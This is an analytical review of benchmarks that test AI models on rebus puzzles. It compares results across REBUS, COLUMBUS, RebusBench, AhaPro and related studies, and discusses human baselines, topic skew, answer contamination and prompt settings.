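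Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2025 or 2026 model on the original 333 puzzles. The lack of scores isn't evidence that models still trail people. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and a current one could have passed 80% without anyone reporting it.

A high score would also be harder to interpret now than in 2024, because a model could have learned the answers in training. Gritsevskiy and colleagues put the dataset online on 9 January 2024, two days before the paper, and it includes the solution to every puzzle. Stevens, in *Training Multimodal AI Systems*, recommended using it to improve such systems. A model could also have picked up some answers from text alone, since Clark's newsletter describes the MARLIN puzzle and then solves it.

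Publishing the puzzles weakened the protection against memorisation that their originality had given. Researchers could check for memorisation by writing new puzzles in the same style and seeing whether a model does much worse on them. A low score on the old puzzles would still be informative, because having seen the answers should only help.

### Too many towns

Critics of the benchmark's content have mostly objected to the amount of geography. Lee and colleagues found that 39.6% of the answers are cities, 27.6% are towns in Massachusetts and 6.0% are Boston-area transit stations. Together these make up 244 of the 333 puzzles. The other 89 fall into 14 categories, seven of which contain three puzzles or fewer.

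Gritsevskiy and colleagues had already admitted that the Massachusetts towns might unfairly help or hurt a model, depending on how well it knew the state. They decided that more puzzles were better than a good spread of topics and styles. To put the scores in context, they broke them down by whether a puzzle involved exact spelling, specific references or reading.

That breakdown doesn't answer the objection, because none of the three labels describes a puzzle's topic, and topic seems to matter. GPT-4o solved only two of the 13 film puzzles, so a set with more film puzzles and fewer town puzzles might well have given it a lower total.

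The preference for more puzzles is easier to defend. Cutting each of the three place categories to 16 puzzles, the size of the next largest category, would have left 137 puzzles and raised the margin of error on GPT-4o's score from about 5.3 points to 8.3. The authors could have kept the larger set and also reported accuracy by category, which would have made the skew easier to judge. Anyone can still calculate those scores from the public outputs.

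Kraaijveld and colleagues also object to the benchmark's reliance on places. They write that the REBUS paper attributes the benchmark's difficulty to world knowledge and to "vertical thinking skills like string manipulation". Vertical thinking means narrowing down the possibilities by logic and rules. They built COLUMBUS to test lateral thinking instead, which means interpreting clues in unconventional ways.

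This summary leaves out much of what the REBUS paper says. The paper's list of required abilities also includes testing hypotheses and understanding what a puzzle's author intended, and it calls better world knowledge necessary but far from sufficient. It also criticizes models for failing to try another approach when the first didn't work. Switching approaches, such as giving up on Megachiroptera and trying BAT, looks a lot like lateral thinking. It was still reasonable to build a test without obscure towns, since a wrong answer on REBUS may only show that the model had never heard of the place.

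### The same models with four options

COLUMBUS has 1,005 puzzles, of which 634 use only text and 371 include at least one icon. A program generated them from lists of common phrases and compound words, using 18 rules for changing the colour, size, direction, position or number of the elements. In one puzzle, the digits 1111 sit inside the word MOON, printed in blue, and the answer is "once in a blue moon". The wrong options include "blue moon" and "over the moon", because the program searches for alternatives that share words or meaning with the puzzle.

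Several models took both tests, with very different results. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Solver | REBUS | COLUMBUS, text | COLUMBUS, icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.0 | 98.0 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4o | 41.7 | 80.9 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.4 | 71.6 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.0 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| LLaVa-1.6-34B | 2.7 | 66.8 | 73.1 |
| BLIP-2 (FLAN-T5-XXL) | 0.9 | 68.2 | 72.0 |

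BLIP-2, an open model that solved three REBUS puzzles, beat Gemini 1.5 Flash on COLUMBUS, although Flash had solved 20 REBUS puzzles. The answer format probably explains much of this, but not all, because the puzzles also differ in content. COLUMBUS is multiple choice, and blind guessing would score 25%. Kraaijveld and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that can only rate how well a text matches an image. It picked the right option for 56.2% of the text puzzles, so a solver can evidently get more than half of them right by matching, without working out an answer.

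GPT-4o has therefore already passed 80% on a set of rebuses, though not really in the sense Clark meant. Lee and colleagues add that puzzles built from fixed rules tend to be repetitive and to lack the surprises of human-made ones. The clean fonts and icons also don't test whether a model can handle messy drawings.

### Everyday phrases without options

Lee and colleagues wanted human-made puzzles that needed less specialised knowledge than those in REBUS. They took 432 from ESL Vault, a website with printable rebuses, and checked and corrected them by hand. The answers are mostly common words and phrases, such as "waterfall" for the word WATER curving downwards. Models had to produce the answer themselves, and a program marked it correct only if it matched the solution exactly.

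OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came first with 54.6%, followed by o4-mini with 48.2% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 40.0%. GPT-4o scored 18.8% on these everyday phrases, less than half its REBUS score, which suggests that obscure places were not its main problem on REBUS.

The comparison is rough, however, because the REBUS prompt names the category of the answer and Lee and colleagues' prompt didn't, and because REBUS marked answers more generously. When Lee's team had GPT-4o judge the answers instead of requiring an exact match, its own score rose to 26.5%, still well below 41.7%.

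When Lee and colleagues replaced the pictures with captions, o4-mini's score fell by 7.1 points and GPT-4o's by 2.7. But o4-mini started with a higher score, and each model lost about 15% of its original score. These similar proportional losses give little support to the researchers' suspicion that captions hurt reasoning models more because these models can no longer go back to the picture while reasoning.

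Movva (2025), in *Reasoning Riddles*, tested three models on 221 puzzles from Instagram, Reddit and Reader's Digest. When asked to answer first and explain afterwards, o3 got 76.0% right, Claude Opus 4 got 42.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 got 30.8%. Telling the models a puzzle's type and theme raised accuracy by about 11 points for Opus, about 5 for Sonnet and less than 1 for o3, compared with asking them to describe the picture before solving it. The category given in the REBUS prompt may likewise have helped some models more than others.

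Both studies found that models struggled with puzzles whose meaning depended on something missing or crossed out. Average accuracy on these puzzles was 23% in Movva's set, and o3 solved four of the 12 in the set from ESL Vault.

### Does a bigger model help?

Kasaei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight*, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from a larger set. Their RebusBench has 1,164 puzzles from the websites ESL Vault and Just Family Fun. In one, the numbers 0, 2 and 3 appear with the word BLAME, and the missing 1 gives "no one to blame". None of the nine models they tested matched more than 8.1% of the answers exactly. They concluded that neither larger models nor more solved examples brought significant improvement, and that "raw compute and data are insufficient" to close the gap.

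Their own results don't fully support the claim about size. With one solved example in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 scored 3.5% with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 7.4% with 32 billion. By the formula used earlier for comparing two scores, this 3.9-point gain has a margin of about 1.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. InternVL 3.5 barely improved between 4 billion and 30 billion parameters with one example, but with three examples it rose from 4.0% to 6.4%, which also exceeds the margin. The larger versions of both models still failed on more than 90% of the puzzles.

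The choice of models is a larger problem. All nine were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The paper mentions GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 in its introduction but leaves testing proprietary models to future work. The prompt also told the models to return only the final answer, in one to five words, without explaining. This ruled out writing down the steps, a severe handicap on a puzzle that takes several. One of the three worked examples was also misleading, because it gave "read between the lines" as the answer for the word READ inside a box.

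The o3 result makes a general ceiling of 10% look very unlikely. No one appears to have run o3 on RebusBench, but the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 has been tested on both sets of puzzles. It scored 3.0% on Lee and colleagues' set and 5.2% on RebusBench with one example, so RebusBench is probably not much harder. Since o3 solved 54.6% of Lee and colleagues' puzzles, it should do far better than 10% on RebusBench.

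This doesn't prove that size alone explains the difference. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length, and it differs from the open models in many other ways. RebusBench shows that small and medium-sized open models do badly when they have to answer immediately. That is a much narrower finding than the paper's conclusion suggests.

### Shared puzzles

The later rebus sets are less independent than they seem. *Re-Bus* (Das, Nandy and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,333 puzzles. Das and colleagues collected 722 from three websites, one of which was again ESL Vault, and made the other 611 by adding distracting backgrounds to existing puzzles. None of the three websites is a source of REBUS puzzles, and the total is not the original 333 plus 1,000 new ones. On their project page, Das and colleagues report that a prompting method that combines picture descriptions with program-like reasoning steps raised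 the accuracy of open models by up to 30%.

Lee and colleagues, Kasaei and colleagues, and Das and colleagues therefore all relied partly on the same public website. A model that had learned the site's answers in training would score higher on all three sets, which would make the agreement between their results look more impressive than it is. REBUS's puzzles were new when it was released, but they covered a narrower range of topics than the other three sets.

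### Which people count as the human baseline?

Human scores vary almost as much as model scores. Kraaijveld and colleagues cite two psychology studies. People solved 74.5% of the Italian rebuses in the first, from 2016, and 53.3% of the 84 British ones in the second, from 2018. Lee and colleagues tested both expert solvers and non-experts, and describe the non-experts as non-native English speakers.

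| Puzzles | Solvers and conditions | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| COLUMBUS, text | Five people, four options per puzzle | 98.0% |
| COLUMBUS, icons | The same five people | 93.2% |
| REBUS | Seven paid people with internet access | 82.0% |
| Lee and colleagues' 432 | Experts | 76.4% |
| Italian rebuses | Participants in the 2016 study | 74.5% |
| British rebuses | Participants in the 2018 study | 53.3% |
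| Lee and colleagues' 432 | Non-experts | 16.4% to 37.2% |

On the 432 puzzles, o3 scored about 22 points below the experts and at least 17 points above the non-experts, so whether it had reached human level depends on which group it is compared with. The non-experts' low scores may reflect limited knowledge of English idioms more than weak reasoning.

The REBUS baseline has a similar weakness, since its participants had internet access. Without it, they might have scored much lower, which would have put Clark's 80% threshold well above human performance rather than just below it.

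### The newest scores

Guo, Qin and colleagues published the most recent results in November 2026. Their paper, *AhaPro*, gives scores for eleven models on 300 Chinese and 100 English rebuses. They removed ambiguous puzzles and then some of the easy ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came first with 57.2%, followed by Kimi K3 with 48.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 27.5%, GPT-5.5 21.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.5%.

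These figures are a poor guide to what the best systems can do. Guo and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 and the two GPT models with their built-in reasoning switched off, and they didn't test the strongest models available by late 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 105 characters of reasoning per puzzle, while Kimi K3 wrote more than 19,000. Three-quarters of the puzzles are in Chinese, which may favour models from Chinese companies. The study also has no human baseline.

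Unfinished replies also affect scores. Doubao 2.1 Pro scored 41.2% with missing answers counted as wrong. In 40 of those cases, it had reached the correct answer before the reply broke off, and counting these as correct would raise its score to about 51%.

GPT-5.6 Sol tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older and smaller model, presumably because Flash could think at length and Sol couldn't. This complicates Clark's idea that rebus scores might track general ability, since a score depends on the test settings as well as the model.

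Guo and colleagues were more interested in how models revise their answers, something the REBUS paper had criticized models for failing to do. They divided each reply into steps, with AI help, and looked for places where the model identified a conflict between its evidence and its answer. Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of the replies with such a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards.

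They then tested whether a model's earlier reasoning kept it from correcting its answer. They stopped two Qwen models just after each had identified a problem with a wrong answer. The model then either continued from its own reasoning or started again with only the picture, the task and a summary of the evidence and the conflict. When Qwen 3.7 Plus started again, it kept its wrong answer in 15 of 60 cases, compared with 34 when it continued. But it got only 11 right, compared with 6, so it often replaced one wrong answer with another. Qwen 3.8 Max showed the same pattern.

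Models also still had trouble recognizing what was in the pictures. On 100 of the puzzles, Guo and colleagues gave three models a written list of facts about the image along with the image. Accuracy rose from 47% to 61% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, from 63% to 73% for Qwen 3.8 Max and from 39% to 55% for Opus 4.8. Some of that gain may come from the choice of facts, since a good description already picks out the details that matter. Adding a hint about the type of wordplay changed the scores by only 5, 1 and −2 points. A year earlier, Lee and colleagues had similarly found that naming the skills a puzzle required raised the scores of GPT-4o and o4-mini by no more than about 2 points.
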